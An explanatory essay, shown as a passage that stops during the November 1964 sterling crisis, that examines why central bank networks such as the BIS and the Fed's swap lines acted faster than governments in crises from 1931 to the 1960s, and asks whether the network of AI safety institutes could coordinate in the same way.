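# Why technocratic networks coordinate faster than heads of government, and whether AI safety institutes could do the same

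## The claim, and what a reader needs to know about central banks

Central banks are the public bodies that issue a country's money, set its short-term interest rates and lend to its commercial banks. In several financial crises since the 1920s, central banks of different countries have agreed on joint action within days. On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) and the European Central Bank (ECB) agreed on a credit line that let the ECB pass dollars to banks in Europe. Agreements between governments often take months. The Fed opened dollar credit lines to the central banks of Japan, Britain and Canada three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, but the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed on more money for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) only in the spring of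 2009. Both dates come from *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (Sheets, Truman and Lowery, 2018), an account by three former officials of the Fed and the US Treasury.

The claim is that technocratic networks coordinate faster than heads of government. A technocratic network is a group of officials from specialised public bodies in several countries who deal with one another directly, without going through foreign ministries. "Heads of government" covers presidents and prime ministers and the diplomacy that others conduct in their name. The claim now matters outside finance because several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks, and in November 2024 these institutes formed an international network. Whether that network could act within days depends a good deal on what allowed central banks to do so.

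There are four usual explanations for why central banks coordinate quickly. Their governors meet regularly in Basel, Switzerland, so they know one another before a crisis starts. They share professional norms, meaning similar training and ideas about what to do in a panic. They have legal independence, the right to take certain decisions without a minister's approval. They also have standing arrangements, agreements signed before a crisis that they can use without new negotiation.

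Besides these four explanations, central banks may also be faster simply because their tasks are different. A central bank that lends dollars for a month expects them back and asks no parliament for money. The G20 leaders were committing public funds from many countries to an institution that would lend them out for years. That would take anyone longer, so a fair comparison has to use similar tasks wherever the record allows.

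### Why banks abroad need dollars

A commercial bank borrows for short periods and lends for long ones, so even a sound bank can run out of cash if its lenders all refuse to renew at once. A lender of last resort is an institution that lends in such a panic when nobody else will. Central banks fill this role because they can create money. Walter Bagehot, a Victorian banker and writer, gave the classic rule that they should lend freely, against good collateral, at a penalty rate. Collateral is property that the lender keeps if the borrower fails to pay, and the penalty rate gives borrowers a reason to return to the market after the panic.

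The rule works well within one currency, but many banks in Europe and Japan also own dollar assets, such as loans to American companies. Fleming and Klagge (2010), in *The Federal Reserve's Foreign Exchange Swap Lines*, explain that these banks are vulnerable because they mostly lack the millions of dollar depositors that American banks have. They have to borrow dollars from other banks, or raise money at home and exchange it for dollars for a fixed period. Allen and Moessner (2010), in *Central bank co-operation and international liquidity in the financial crisis of 2008-9*, give the example of a Hungarian bank that financed Swiss franc mortgages by taking deposits in forints and swapping them into francs. The mortgages lasted far longer than the funding, so the bank had to keep renewing the funding.

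When renewals stop, a bank needs foreign currency that its home central bank cannot create. The ECB, for example, can create unlimited euros but no dollars. It can sell its foreign currency reserves, but the euro area had only about $200 billion of these in 2008, and by December of that year, Sheets and colleagues report, the ECB had borrowed more than $310 billion from the Fed. It could also buy dollars in the market with euros, but it would then compete with the banks it was trying to help. The IMF lends foreign currency too, but to governments, usually on conditions and after negotiation. Sahasrabuddhe (2025), in *Bankers' Trust*, a history of central bank lending over the past century, calls negotiation time a crucial weakness of such loans in a crisis. The remaining source is the Fed, the only institution that can create more dollars.

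### A swap line, step by step

A swap line is an agreement by which one central bank lends its currency to another in exchange for the borrower's currency, and both promise to reverse the exchange later at the same rate. The ECB funded its first dollar loan of the 2007 crisis this way. On 12 December 2007 it announced that the Fed would supply up to $20 billion (ECB, 2007). The first instalment was $10 billion for 28 days, from 20 December to 17 January, according to the ECB's *Tender procedure for provision of US dollars to Eurosystem counterparties* (2007). This example assumes an exchange rate of $1.44 to the euro, roughly the market rate that week.

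On 20 December the ECB sells the Fed €6.94 billion for $10 billion. The dollars go into the ECB's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The euros go into the Fed's account at the ECB and stay there. At the same time, the two banks agree to a second transaction that obliges the ECB to buy back its €6.94 billion on 17 January for exactly $10 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Central bank liquidity swaps* describes the same pair of transactions for every swap line of this type.

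In between, the central banks of the euro area lend the dollars to commercial banks, which bid for anything from $10 million to $1 billion each. The bidders did not know the interest rate in advance. The ECB had tied it to the result of an auction that the Fed was holding for banks in the United States, and that auction, according to the Federal Reserve (2007), produced a rate of 4.65 per cent. With the 360-day year that money markets use, the interest comes to

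$10 billion × 0.0465 × 28/360 ≈ $36.2 million.

During this first phase, the ECB handed everything it earned on the dollars to the Fed, while the Fed paid no interest on the euros. Sheets and colleagues attribute this to the ECB's wish to look like a mere conduit for American help with a problem it regarded as American.

Suppose the euro falls to $1.30 by 17 January. The Fed's €6.94 billion would fetch only about $9.03 billion in the market, but the contract fixed the Fed's selling price at $1.44, so it takes no exchange-rate loss. It would also have made no gain had the euro risen. The euro area's central banks do carry a currency risk, because a commercial bank could fail while it owes them dollars, leaving them with collateral in euros that may have lost value against the dollar. They therefore asked for an extra margin of 17 per cent. A bank that borrowed $1 billion, or €694 million,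 had to pledge assets worth about €812 million after the ordinary deductions.

The Fed's partners also carry the credit risk. Even if every commercial borrower defaulted, the ECB would still owe the Fed the full $10 billion. The Fed's remaining risk is that the ECB itself fails to pay, in which case the Fed keeps the euros. Sheets and colleagues put that risk at essentially zero. The Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines* reports that the Fed's partners completed every swap of 2007 to 2010 on the agreed terms.

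This division of risk probably saves more time than any other feature of the contract. The Fed had considered lending directly to foreign commercial banks, against collateral that their own central banks would hold and certify. That would have meant judging the soundness of many banks it hardly knew and valuing assets in currencies it did not deal in. With a swap line, it has to judge only one central bank. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, said in November 2008 that the domestic central bank "can best assess the strength of each institution" and its needs.

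### What happens in Basel

The regular meetings take place at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. It dates from 1930, when its main job was to handle Germany's First World War reparations. That job ended within a few years, and the BIS became a bank for central banks and a place for them to talk. Stefan Gerlach, a former BIS economist, told Swissinfo that it was "more of a conference centre with a bank attached".

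Central bank governors meet at the BIS every two months, and BIS's *The Basel Process* lists the sessions. The most important is probably the Global Economy Meeting, which brings together 30 governors from economies that produce about four fifths of the world's output, with another 22 governors as observers. They discuss the world economy and guide three committees of specialists, on financial markets, on payments and on the financial system as a whole. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, succeeded the Fed's Jerome Powell as chair in May 2026, as BIS's *Appointment* (2025) had announced the previous November. A smaller group of 19, the Economic Consultative Committee, prepares proposals for the meeting. There is also a session for all 63 member central banks, though the BIS has suspended Russia's central bank from all of these meetings.

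According to the Wikipedia article *Bank for International Settlements*, governors arrive on Sunday for a dinner that is an important chance to talk informally, and the Global Economy Meeting follows on Monday morning. The dinner is closed to outsiders, and Gerlach said governors can complain there about their finance ministers without worrying that the public will hear.

Outsiders can read little of what is said at these meetings. BIS's *Central Bank Governance Forum* states that one group that meets alongside the governors does not publish its agendas or discussions. For older meetings, historians depend on whatever notes someone happened to take. *Central bank cooperation and US dollar liquidity* (Schenk, 2020), a lecture by an Oxford historian, reconstructs a Basel meeting of January 1967 from pencil notes in the BIS archives. The secrecy may well help the governors speak frankly, but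 it also makes the meetings' value hard to check, because the best evidence for what they contribute is the later testimony of people who enjoyed going to them.

Even so, if a crisis broke out on a random day, the next Basel meeting would be about a month away on average, so governors can hardly settle most emergency measures there. If the meetings speed up coordination, they must do it indirectly, by making it easier for governors to telephone each other in a crisis. Agreements reached in Basel also aren't binding. The common standards that committees negotiate there take effect only as each country adopts them under its own law.

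### Cooperation and coordination

Schenk uses "cooperation" to mean sharing information, research and good practice, and "coordination" to mean applying common rules or standards, which requires members to give up some control. The distinction matters for any measurement of speed. Borio and Toniolo, in *One Hundred and Thirty Years of Central Bank Cooperation*, call both "cooperation", either "low-key" or "high-profile", which makes it harder to see where members begin to give up control.

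Her example is the Basel Committee on bank supervision, which the central bank governors of the main industrial countries set up after bank troubles in the summer of 1974. The governors wanted an early warning system for banking crises that crossed borders. The committee's chairman, George Blunden of the Bank of England, rejected the idea at its first meeting. The members settled for exchanging good practice and confidential knowledge, which they called gossip. This technocratic network was willing to cooperate but not to coordinate, even though its members met regularly and shared a profession.

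Schenk counts the swap lines of 2008 as coordination. That seems right, though each swap line required little commitment. It involved two parties, lasted a few weeks, and had its exit terms written into the contract. A rule on how much capital banks must hold, by contrast, binds every member for years and burdens some more than others. That central banks can agree a swap in days is therefore weak evidence of how fast they, or any other network of officials, could agree a rule.

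### Where the days go

Response time is the number of days between the first public sign of a crisis and the day a joint measure takes effect. It has four parts. Officials have to recognize that the crisis calls for joint action, agree with their counterparts on what to do, and each get authority at home. Then somebody has to carry out the measure, which for a swap means contracts, accounts, an auction and a payment.

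Most of the time taken to arrange the loan of December 2007 passed before the Fed voted on it. The first clear public sign of trouble came on 9 August, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three of its funds. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Fed body that sets interest rates and approves swap lines, voted for the ECB's line on 6 December, the same day that the ECB said it was interested. The dollars arrived on 20 December. Obtaining authority took the Fed almost no time and carrying out the loan took two weeks, but 119 of the 133 days had passed before the vote. The response as a whole was not fast, although the people involved met often, had similar training and needed no minister's signature.

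Each explanation ought to shorten particular steps:

| Explanation | Steps it should shorten | How |
|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings | Noticing, agreeing | Governors hear of trouble early and already know whom to call |
| Shared professional norms | Agreeing | Officials read the same signs alike and favour the same remedy |
| Legal independence | Obtaining authority | No minister or parliament has to approve |
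| Standing arrangements | Agreeing, obtaining authority, carrying out | The partners settled terms, approvals and accounts beforehand |

These differences can be tested against the historical record. If meetings matter most, central banks whose governors seldom sit in the inner groups at Basel should wait longer for help. If legal independence matters most, central banks that answer to a minister should be slow to obtain authority. The 1960s are a good test of the second prediction, because the Fed built a network of credit lines with European central banks in that decade, and most of those banks regained their independence only in the 1990s, as *Bankers' Trust* recounts. Shared norms are the hardest to test. Sahasrabuddhe objects that some of the central bankers who received the Fed's help in 2008 had no training as economists, and that the governors of the 1920s often had similar careers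 in private banking and still disagreed about what to do. Standing arrangements offer the clearest test because their start dates are known. The Fed and five other central banks made their swap lines permanent in October 2013, so the way much the same institutions handled crises before and after that date can be compared.

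## The 1920s to 1931: personal friendships, and a rescue that came too late

Central banks lent to one another long before they used swap lines in a crisis. In the 1920s much of this lending went through Montagu Norman, who became governor of the Bank of England in 1920, and Benjamin Strong, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), the part of the Fed that deals with foreign central banks. They did most of their business through private letters and visits. Strong wrote to Norman in 1921 that in none of their business relations "has the personal relation played so large a part as in banking".

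They wanted to bring Europe back to the gold standard, which most countries had suspended during the First World War. A central bank on the gold standard exchanged its banknotes for gold at a fixed price, and the law usually required it to hold gold or foreign currency worth a certain share of those notes. A country that held too little had to borrow before it could return. Sahasrabuddhe recounts that Strong won the support of the US Treasury and the bankers at J. P. Morgan for a large loan to help Britain return in 1925.

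Belgium's experience suggests how much depended on the people involved. In 1925 Strong and Fernand Hautain, governor of the National Bank of Belgium, arranged a line of credit from New York, with similar credits from Norman and other Europeans. But Strong found out that the Belgian central bank had not secured its autonomy from the government, and that Hautain had kept this from him. He withdrew and the loan fell through. He said Hautain's handling of the matter had discouraged him more than the figures had. Louis Franck replaced Hautain in October 1926. Norman described him to Strong as "a gentleman, who speaks English beautifully" and vouched for him, and the central banks soon arranged a new credit. They kept it so quiet that Émile Moreau, governor of the Bank of France, learned of it only later.

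Sahasrabuddhe takes this as evidence that trust between governors decided who could borrow, regardless of a country's finances. That may be right, but trust is hard to separate from information here. A lender has good reason to drop a borrower who conceals whether his bank answers to ministers, even if he likes him. Legal independence also mattered, but as something Strong expected of borrowers rather than as a way to lend faster.

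None of this was fast. The Belgians waited from 1925 until at least October 1926. They could wait because the loan was meant to support a currency reform, not to stop a panic. Harry Siepmann, a Bank of England official, drew the same distinction in the summer of 1931, according to *Central Bank Cooperation 1930-1932, A Reappraisal* (Flores Zendejas and Nodari, 2023). He argued that the older kind of cooperation helped countries get onto the gold standard, whereas a central bank in a panic needs foreign currency at once. The loans of the 1920s are therefore poor evidence of what Norman and Strong could have done in a week.

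### After Strong

Strong died in October 1928. George Harrison, his deputy since 1920, succeeded him and stayed on friendly terms with Norman. But power within the Fed moved from New York to the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. Between February and May 1929 the Board turned down ten requests from Harrison to raise the rate at which the New York Fed lent to banks.

Two other central banks changed governors in 1930. At the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, the former chancellor Hans Luther replaced Hjalmar Schacht, a close friend of Norman's. At the Bank of France, Clément Moret replaced Moreau, whom Norman disliked and distrusted, and relations between London and Paris improved.

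The BIS opened in the same year. Norman had long wanted a club for central bankers, and a new plan for German reparations gave him the opportunity. The US Congress did not allow the Fed to take part (Hansen 2008, *Central Bank Cooperation at the Periphery*), so American commercial banks led by J. P. Morgan bought shares instead. Harrison even avoided Basel on his trips to Europe. The BIS could lend to central banks against good collateral, but not to governments. It could not create money, so it could lend only its own capital and what governments and central banks chose to deposit.

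Flores Zendejas and Nodari argue that nobody had designed the BIS as a lender of last resort. Its general manager, Pierre Quesnay, sketched informal rules for emergency lending in July 1930. A note at the Bank of England in January 1931 was about how the BIS should respond if a central bank needed help with failing commercial banks. Austria was its example of a country that would probably cope. According to Hansen, the note put the short-term debts of Austria's banks at about 600 million schillings, while the central bank held up to 395 million in gold and foreign currency as cover for its banknotes and up to 513 million in other foreign currency.

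Those reserves were smaller than they looked. In *The Creditanstalt Crisis of 1931*, Gil Aguado (2001) used Bank of England documents to show that the Austrian National Bank had been placing dollars with British and American banks on the understanding that they would lend the same amount to the Credit-Anstalt, Austria's largest bank. The arrangement secretly compensated the Credit-Anstalt for taking over a bankrupt rival in 1929. The National Bank still counted the dollars in its published reserves.

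### Thirty-six days in Vienna

On Friday 8 May 1931 the Credit-Anstalt told the Austrian government that its losses for 1930 equalled 85 per cent of its shareholders' equity. The government, the National Bank and the Austrian Rothschilds put together a rescue over the weekend and announced it, along with the losses, on Monday 11 May. Depositors started a run anyway. It soon became a run on the schilling as well, because Austrians remembered the hyperinflation of a few years earlier and moved their savings into foreign currency, which the National Bank had to supply.

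| Date in 1931 | Days since the announcement | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May | 7 | The BIS board decides on a credit of 100 million schillings (about $14 million) |
| 31 May | 20 | The credit is ready |
| 5 June | 25 | The National Bank has spent it and asks for another |
| By 10 June | 30 | The BIS board agrees to a second credit, with a condition |
| 16 June | 36 | France issues an ultimatum and the Bank of England lends on its own |

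The first week went fairly well. The Austrians asked Siepmann to come to Vienna, but he declined, writing that joint action through Basel had replaced action by individual central banks. The BIS sent one of its managers, Francis Rodd, on the day of the announcement. Luckily, governors from much of Europe were about to gather in Basel for the BIS's annual meeting on 19 May. The board decided on the credit on 18 May, and Gates McGarrah, the BIS's American president, wrote to the governors that the Austrians would probably need the money that week.

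They got it thirteen days later. Hansen blames the delay on political problems and the difficulty of coordinating so many independent central banks, and his Nordic examples illustrate this well. Ivar Rooth of Sweden wanted to contribute, but his colleagues in Stockholm overruled him. Finland would join only if everybody did. The Danish delegate first reasoned that Denmark might need such help one day, then heard about Sweden's decision and dropped out with some relief. Norway refused without giving a reason. Yet these refusals can't have caused much delay, because the Danish delegate reported on 19 May that other central banks had already subscribed the whole sum.

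A dispute about the Credit-Anstalt's debts probably caused more of the delay. McGarrah wrote that foreign central banks were unwilling to support the National Bank if it had to take on those debts too. Hansen's later book, *There Will Be the Devil to Pay* (2025), describes Austrian talk of a moratorium, a legal suspension of payments, while central bankers and foreign creditors wanted a guarantee. The Austrian government guaranteed the debts, which put two thirds of its annual budget at risk, according to EBSCO's *Credit-Anstalt Bank of Austria Fails*. Hansen reports that the BIS released the credit at about the time the threat of a moratorium passed. If the dispute was the main cause of the delay, the central banks had the money ready and were waiting for the Austrian government to act.

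By the end of May, ten central banks and the BIS had agreed to contribute, as the New Zealand Herald's *Austrian Currency* (1931) reported from London. Twenty days was quick compared with the 133 that passed in 2007 before the Fed's dollars reached Europe. But the sum was tiny, since the Credit-Anstalt alone owed foreign banks more than $100 million in short-term debt. The National Bank spent all of it in less than a week and asked for more on 5 June, the same day the *Wall Street Journal* praised the BIS for having "satisfactorily cleaned up" the crisis.

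The BIS board agreed to a second credit between 5 and 10 June, after what Hansen calls a prolonged discussion. This time it required the Austrian government to borrow 150 million schillings abroad for two or three years. The condition was reasonable, because short-term money was leaving Austria as fast as it arrived, but it made the rescue depend on other governments. Germany could not afford to help alone and Britain refused to take the lead, which left France. Austria and Germany had announced plans for a customs union in March, and the French government wanted Austria to give them up.

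According to Gil Aguado, the Austrians and the French bankers had settled nearly all the terms by the evening of Friday 12 June and lacked only the French government's approval. The National Bank was due to publish its reserves in the middle of the following week, and everyone involved expected the figures to cause a panic. On Tuesday 16 June, the French minister in Vienna presented an ultimatum. Austria had to place its finances under the control of the League of Nations and renounce the customs union in writing by eight o'clock that evening, because any later agreement would not get the money there in time. The Austrian government refused, and it fell.

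The Bank of England then advanced the money itself. Norman told Harrison by telephone that the Bank had decided this "unwillingly", at a meeting that afternoon, because a moratorium in Austria would spread to its neighbours and probably to Germany. A press report of 18 June, headed *The Bank of England*, put the loan at 150 million schillings, and *Austrian Finances* (Otago Daily Times, 1931) put it at £4.5 million. The Bank made this decision, the quickest of the Austrian crisis, alone and in one afternoon, five weeks after its own official had called such action out of date.

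French pressure may have gone further than the ultimatum. Rodd calculated that two banks in Vienna with French ties or sympathies had been withdrawing far more foreign currency from the National Bank than they seemed to need. Gil Aguado concludes that France worsened the run to force Austria to give in, but Rodd's figures alone don't establish who ordered the withdrawals.

### A hundred million dollars in a week

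The panic reached Germany in June. Sahasrabuddhe reports that Luther asked Norman for $100 million and received it about a week later from the Bank of England, the Fed, the Bank of France and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Each lent $25 million, according to the BIS's *Second Annual Report* (1932). Four lenders had to agree instead of eleven, and they had less to argue about because their shares were equal. They had also watched the Austrian crisis for more than a month and feared that it would spread.

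The loan helped the Reichsbank for a few weeks at most. Foreigners kept withdrawing their money, partly because the German chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, had threatened to stop paying reparations. On 20 June the American president, Herbert Hoover, proposed a one-year pause in reparations and war debts, but France objected, and Harrison and Norman thought the resulting delay wasted much of the benefit. The Reichsbank's reserves fell below the legal minimum. By 9 July it could give no more help to the Danatbank, one of Germany's large banks, and Luther set off by private plane to ask for $1 billion.

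This was ten times the first credit, and the governors in Basel decided it was a matter for governments. The French government was willing to lend up to $300 million if Germany abandoned the customs union and made other concessions, such as suspending work on two battleships. Luther could not accept without consulting Berlin, and the talks lasted more than a month without result. The Danatbank failed on 13 July, and the German government closed the country's banks for two days. In September Britain left the gold standard.

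In its annual report, the BIS insisted that it had only ever regarded the 1931 credits as a chance for others to act, not as remedies. This claim is somewhat self-serving, but the German case supports it. Central banks could agree within a week on a sum that each could spare for a short time, but when Luther asked for ten times as much, they were no faster than ministers.

### Rival accounts of the failure

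Sahasrabuddhe blames the loss of personal trust. In her account, Norman and Strong had found ways around their governments in the 1920s, while the governors of 1931 hardly tried. Some of the evidence supports her. Luther was so afraid of a snub that he avoided applying directly to the Bank of France, and Moret could not understand why. When Schacht returned to the Reichsbank in 1933, Norman went back to making private arrangements with him.

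The dates fit her account less well. Luther was an outsider whom other central bankers saw as a politician, yet he obtained $100 million in a week. Norman got on better with Moret than he had with Moreau, but the Austrian loan still failed in Paris. More trust might have saved some of the thirteen days in May, but it is hard to see how friendship between central bankers would have changed the French government's mind by eight o'clock on 16 June.

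The economic historian Charles Kindleberger thought the world lacked a leading power, because Britain could no longer steady the system and the United States was not yet willing to. He believed that massive, timely help could have stopped the runs. His account explains the small sums better than any other. A lender with enough money would not have needed ten partners or French approval, and the Bank of England, which did act alone, was soon losing its own reserves. His account explains the delay in May less well, since even a very rich lender would have asked who was going to pay the Credit-Anstalt's debts.

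More money might not have been enough, either. Flora Macher, of the London School of Economics, finds that Austria's large banks were insolvent because they had lent heavily to industrial companies that did badly in the 1920s. Bagehot's rule is meant for sound banks that have run short of cash. A bigger and faster loan might have protected the schilling, but somebody would still have had to bear the banks' losses.

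Barry Eichengreen, another economic historian, stresses gold-standard commitments and domestic politics. Central banks that had to keep reserves against their own notes had little to lend, and the Austrians were trying to defend a fixed exchange rate while losing reserves. He also argued that central banks were unlikely to work together successfully while their governments were quarrelling. This is clearly the best explanation for what happened from 12 to 16 June, because the bankers had almost agreed when a government stopped them.

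The German credit fits poorly with a strong version of this view. The Bank of France lent the Reichsbank $25 million in the same month that the French government was trying to break up the customs union. Politics seems to have blocked loans that needed a government's approval, but not small, short-term credits between central banks. Similarly, monetary officials from the United States, Britain and France began talks in London on 9 June 1933 and had agreed by the middle of the month to hold their currencies steady for six weeks, but President Franklin Roosevelt vetoed the plan.

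Flores Zendejas and Nodari defend the BIS. They point out that many newspapers of the time praised its speed, and that historians have judged it by a task its founders never gave it. They mostly blame governments for keeping central banks from giving the BIS more to lend. The best evidence both for and against this view is an emergency fund the BIS tried to set up in the middle of the crisis.

### What the central banks had and what they lacked

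Regular meetings and shared professional norms, two of the four explanations for speed, were both present in 1931. The BIS board met every month, and in May it reached a decision within a week of the bad news, but the Austrians still had to wait for the money. The norms that Norman, Harrison and their colleagues shared were at best a partial help, because their belief in Bagehot's rule favoured lending quickly but their belief in the gold standard kept the sums small.

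Some central banks had more legal independence than others. The Bank of England could commit itself in an afternoon, as the theory predicts, but Harrison could not commit the New York Fed without approval from the Board in Washington. The Bank of Italy submitted its decisions to Mussolini, and Norway's central bank needed an act of parliament even to buy shares in the BIS.

The BIS noticed the lack of standing arrangements and on 13 June asked central banks to deposit foreign currency in a "Special Account". It could lend from this account in an emergency after telephoning the largest contributors. The Fed put in about $9.7 million. The Bank of France offered $2 million but wanted to approve each loan, and Norman would commit Britain only if other powerful central banks joined. The Dutch, Belgian and Swiss central banks refused, although all three held reserves well above their legal minimum.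 The Dutch first said that their statutes forbade it, then two months later cited economic difficulties.

Flores Zendejas and Nodari attribute these replies to government influence. They have good evidence for Italy and for Lithuania, whose central bank would help only countries with which its government had normal relations. The Dutch and Swiss central banks seem more likely to have preferred to keep their money. McGarrah complained to Harrison that they were "growing wealthier thanks to the miseries of others". The BIS had planned to open the account on 15 June, the day before the French ultimatum.

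## 1961 to 1971: credit lines agreed in advance

In June 1931 the BIS asked central banks to set aside emergency money after a crisis had already begun. In the 1960s central banks agreed credit lines in advance, so the decade is the first real test of whether standing arrangements help a network act quickly.

### Why the pound and the dollar kept coming under attack

At Bretton Woods in 1944, the Allied governments agreed on fixed exchange rates. The United States promised to exchange other countries' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, and those countries tied their currencies to the dollar. From 1949 the pound's fixed rate was $2.80, and the Bank of England had to keep it between $2.78 and $2.82. Whenever the pound fell to the lower limit, the Bank had to buy pounds with dollars.

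This let speculators bet against the pound at little risk. Britain might devalue a weak pound by lowering its fixed price, but nobody expected it to raise that price. Someone who borrowed £1 million and sold it at $2.78 would at worst have to buy it back at $2.82, losing $40,000 plus interest. If Britain devalued to $2.40, as it eventually did, they would make $380,000 before interest. Naef (2022), in *The 1964–1967 Currency Crisis*, describes such bets as practically free of risk. International companies with money in London had much the same reason to move it. Newton (2007), in *The two sterling crises of 1964 and the decision not to devalue*, puts overseas holdings of sterling in September 1964 at £4,572 million, five times Britain's published reserves, which left the country about as exposed to a run as a bank.

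The dollar had a similar weakness. The United States paid out more abroad than it took in, and foreign central banks could exchange their dollars for American gold. The economist Robert Triffin pointed out in 1960 that if the deficits stopped, the world would run short of reserves, and if they continued, foreign claims would outgrow the gold. Investors who lost faith in the pound often bought gold instead of dollars. Naef finds that from 1964 to 1967, the dollar price of gold tended to rise when the pound's price for delivery in three months fell. The pound explains only a small part of the movement in gold, but American officials believed in the connection and were willing to spend a lot of money on that basis.

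Governments had founded the IMF to deal with such problems, but Schenk says limited resources, slow procedures and conditions handicapped it. In 1961 a group of rich members, the Group of Ten, promised to lend the IMF up to $6 billion more. The Group had to approve each use of the money, and a working party of the OECD, a club of industrial countries, would then keep the borrower's finances under review. Applications also tended to leak, and the market then learned that the borrower was in trouble. The IMF could move quickly when it had settled the terms beforehand. In 1964 Britain could hope for $2.5 billion. It could draw $1 billion of that rapidly under an existing standby agreement, but it would have had to negotiate for the rest.

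### A weekend in Basel

In March 1961 Germany and the Netherlands raised the value of their currencies by 5 per cent. Speculators sold pounds, and much of the money went to Germany and Switzerland. Max Iklé, who ran the Swiss National Bank's banking operations, decided to send some of it back. Sahasrabuddhe recounts that over breakfast at that month's Basel meeting, Iklé offered $310 million for three months to Roy Bridge, who managed the Bank of England's foreign currency business. Bridge refused, but his governor, Cameron Cobbold, was more receptive and spent the rest of the weekend collecting credits from other continental central banks, which brought the total to about $1 billion.

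Under these Basel arrangements, each lender deposited dollars or its own currency with the Bank of England for three months, with the deposit's value guaranteed. The lenders could renew these deposits up to three times. If the Bank still could not repay them, Britain had to borrow from the IMF. It did so later that year, borrowing $1.5 billion. In effect, the central banks lent at once and left the IMF to take over when it was ready.

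They went ahead with little formal authority. Iklé wanted assurance that the British government would never block his dollars. Maurice Parsons of the Bank of England said he could not give that assurance on the government's behalf, but that only a war between Britain and Switzerland could make a block conceivable. Iklé won over a sceptical colleague, Walter Schwegler, during a drive from Zurich to Berne.

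The regular meetings clearly helped here, though partly by luck, because the crisis came shortly before a meeting, as the Austrian crisis had in May 1931. The BIS hosted the meetings but did not devise the arrangements. In 1962 the central banks turned these arrangements into a looser system of bilateral credits that also included Canada, Japan and the United States, and the BIS passed on information about who had offered what.

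### Coombs and the swap network

Charles Coombs, the New York Fed's vice-president for foreign business, wanted something more permanent. In January 1962 he visited Julien-Pierre Koszul of the Bank of France at his Paris apartment. Koszul suggested a plain three-month swap of francs for dollars. They settled on $50 million, and this swap line became the model for the rest.

Coombs then toured Europe. Coombs (1963) reported in *Treasury and Federal Reserve Foreign Exchange Operations* that by March 1963 the network included ten foreign central banks and the BIS, with lines worth $1.1 billion. By 1971 the limits totalled $11.7 billion, and the members were the BIS and the central banks of Austria, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. In 1967 the FOMC tried to work out what the members had in common but could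 not find a rule. In 1970 it turned Ireland down because it did not want to encourage other small states.

Once the Fed and a partner had agreed on a credit limit, drawing on the line was easy. On Friday 11 September 1964, a Bank of England official telephoned the New York Fed to say he would need $15 million or $20 million for Tuesday and would send a cable on Monday. Naef (2022), in *Cooperation and the Fed Swap Network*, notes that the Fed's record of the call reads as though the British were informing the Fed, not asking it. The dollars usually arrived within a day. The Bank had to publish its own reserves regularly, but the Fed published only the limit of each line and not the amount drawn, so the Bank could borrow without alarming the market.

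A drawing lasted three months, and the partners understood that they would normally renew it only once. In practice the Bank of England kept coming back, as Naef's figures for its line show:

| Year | Drawn ($ million) | Repaid | Owed at year-end | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 1964 | 1,370 | 1,170 | 200 | 750 |
| 1965 | 1,765 | 1,490 | 475 | 750 |
| 1966 | 625 | 750 | 350 | 1,350 |
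| 1967 | 1,650 | 950 | 1,050 | 1,500 |
| 1968 | 2,045 | 1,945 | 1,150 | 2,000 |
| 1969 | 795 | 1,295 | 650 | 2,000 |
| 1970 | 400 | 1,050 | 0 | 2,000 |

From 1964 to 1969 the average debt was about 43 per cent of Britain's reserves. As late as January 1966 James Callaghan, the finance minister, tended to assume that he could keep the money for more than six months.

### Who wanted the lines

Historians disagree about where the network came from. Schenk argues that the Fed pushed it on reluctant Europeans. She finds, in the records of Coombs's conversations in the spring of 1962, central bankers who saw no point in standing lines and worried that the Fed would use them to counter their own market operations. Parsons wrote that the proposal had symbolic value, but that on its merits as an exchange operation he could only recommend rejecting it. Coombs had hoped for a British line of up to $300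 million, and Bridge negotiated him down to $50 million.

Sahasrabuddhe traces the idea to Basel and the continent. Iklé suggested a swap of francs for dollars to Coombs in February 1961, and Koszul supplied the formula a year later. Much of this comes from Coombs's memoir, which is dedicated to the governor of the Bank of Italy and full of warmth towards his European friends. Some of her archival evidence shows less warmth. Jacques Brunet, the governor of the Bank of France, wrote in May 1962 that large lines with no end date were wrong in principle, and Bridge admitted that he "had not yet come to trust" Coombs. Lord Cromer, who succeeded Cobbold as governor in 1961, helped to change Bridge's mind by reporting that Iklé and Johannes Tüngeler of the Bundesbank, the German central bank, had vouched for the Fed's behaviour.

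Both accounts can be largely right, because a swap is different from a standing line. The continental bankers proposed single swaps to deal with a problem they already had, while Coombs wanted to keep lines open for problems that had not yet arisen. The Europeans resisted the standing lines. The Bank of England accepted its line in 1962 mainly as a favour to the Americans, but two years later it drew $1.37 billion.

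### Two weeks in November 1964

By September 1964 the Bank of England had $1 billion of three-month credit ready, half from the Fed and half from the central banks of Canada and six European countries. In October the Labour Party under Harold Wilson won a general election, and the new government announced an expected external deficit of £800 million for the year. (Statisticians later cut the figure to £376 million.)

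Selling of the pound became heavy after 11 November, when Callaghan presented a budget that raised pensions as well as taxes. Investors expected the Bank of England to raise Bank Rate, its official interest rate, on Thursday 19 November, but it did not. The next day Cromer told Callaghan that the Bank had used all its credits except $220 million on the Fed's line. These credits had supported the pound all autumn without new negotiation, but once they ran out the central banks had to reach a new agreement.

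On Saturday 21 November ministers decided to raise Bank Rate from 5 to 7 per cent, and asked for studies of a floating pound in case that failed. The rise took effect on Monday. The pound recovered that morning, but by midday people were selling it again. On Tuesday the Bank lost £87 million.

Cromer was reluctant to ask for more help, and had been telling ministers that foreign lenders would want spending cuts first. At half past ten on Tuesday evening, in Downing Street, Wilson told him to raise the money anyway. When Cromer repeated his objection, Wilson replied that he would have "no alternative but to go to the country". He expected to win an election against foreign bankers, and would then be free to devalue the pound or let it float. Cromer had to take the threat seriously whether or not Wilson meant it. The writer Clive Ponting later called it a bluff, but Newton thinks Wilson was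 serious, since ministers had already asked for the studies and Wilson had his economic advisers in Downing Street that day to prepare papers on devaluing and floating.

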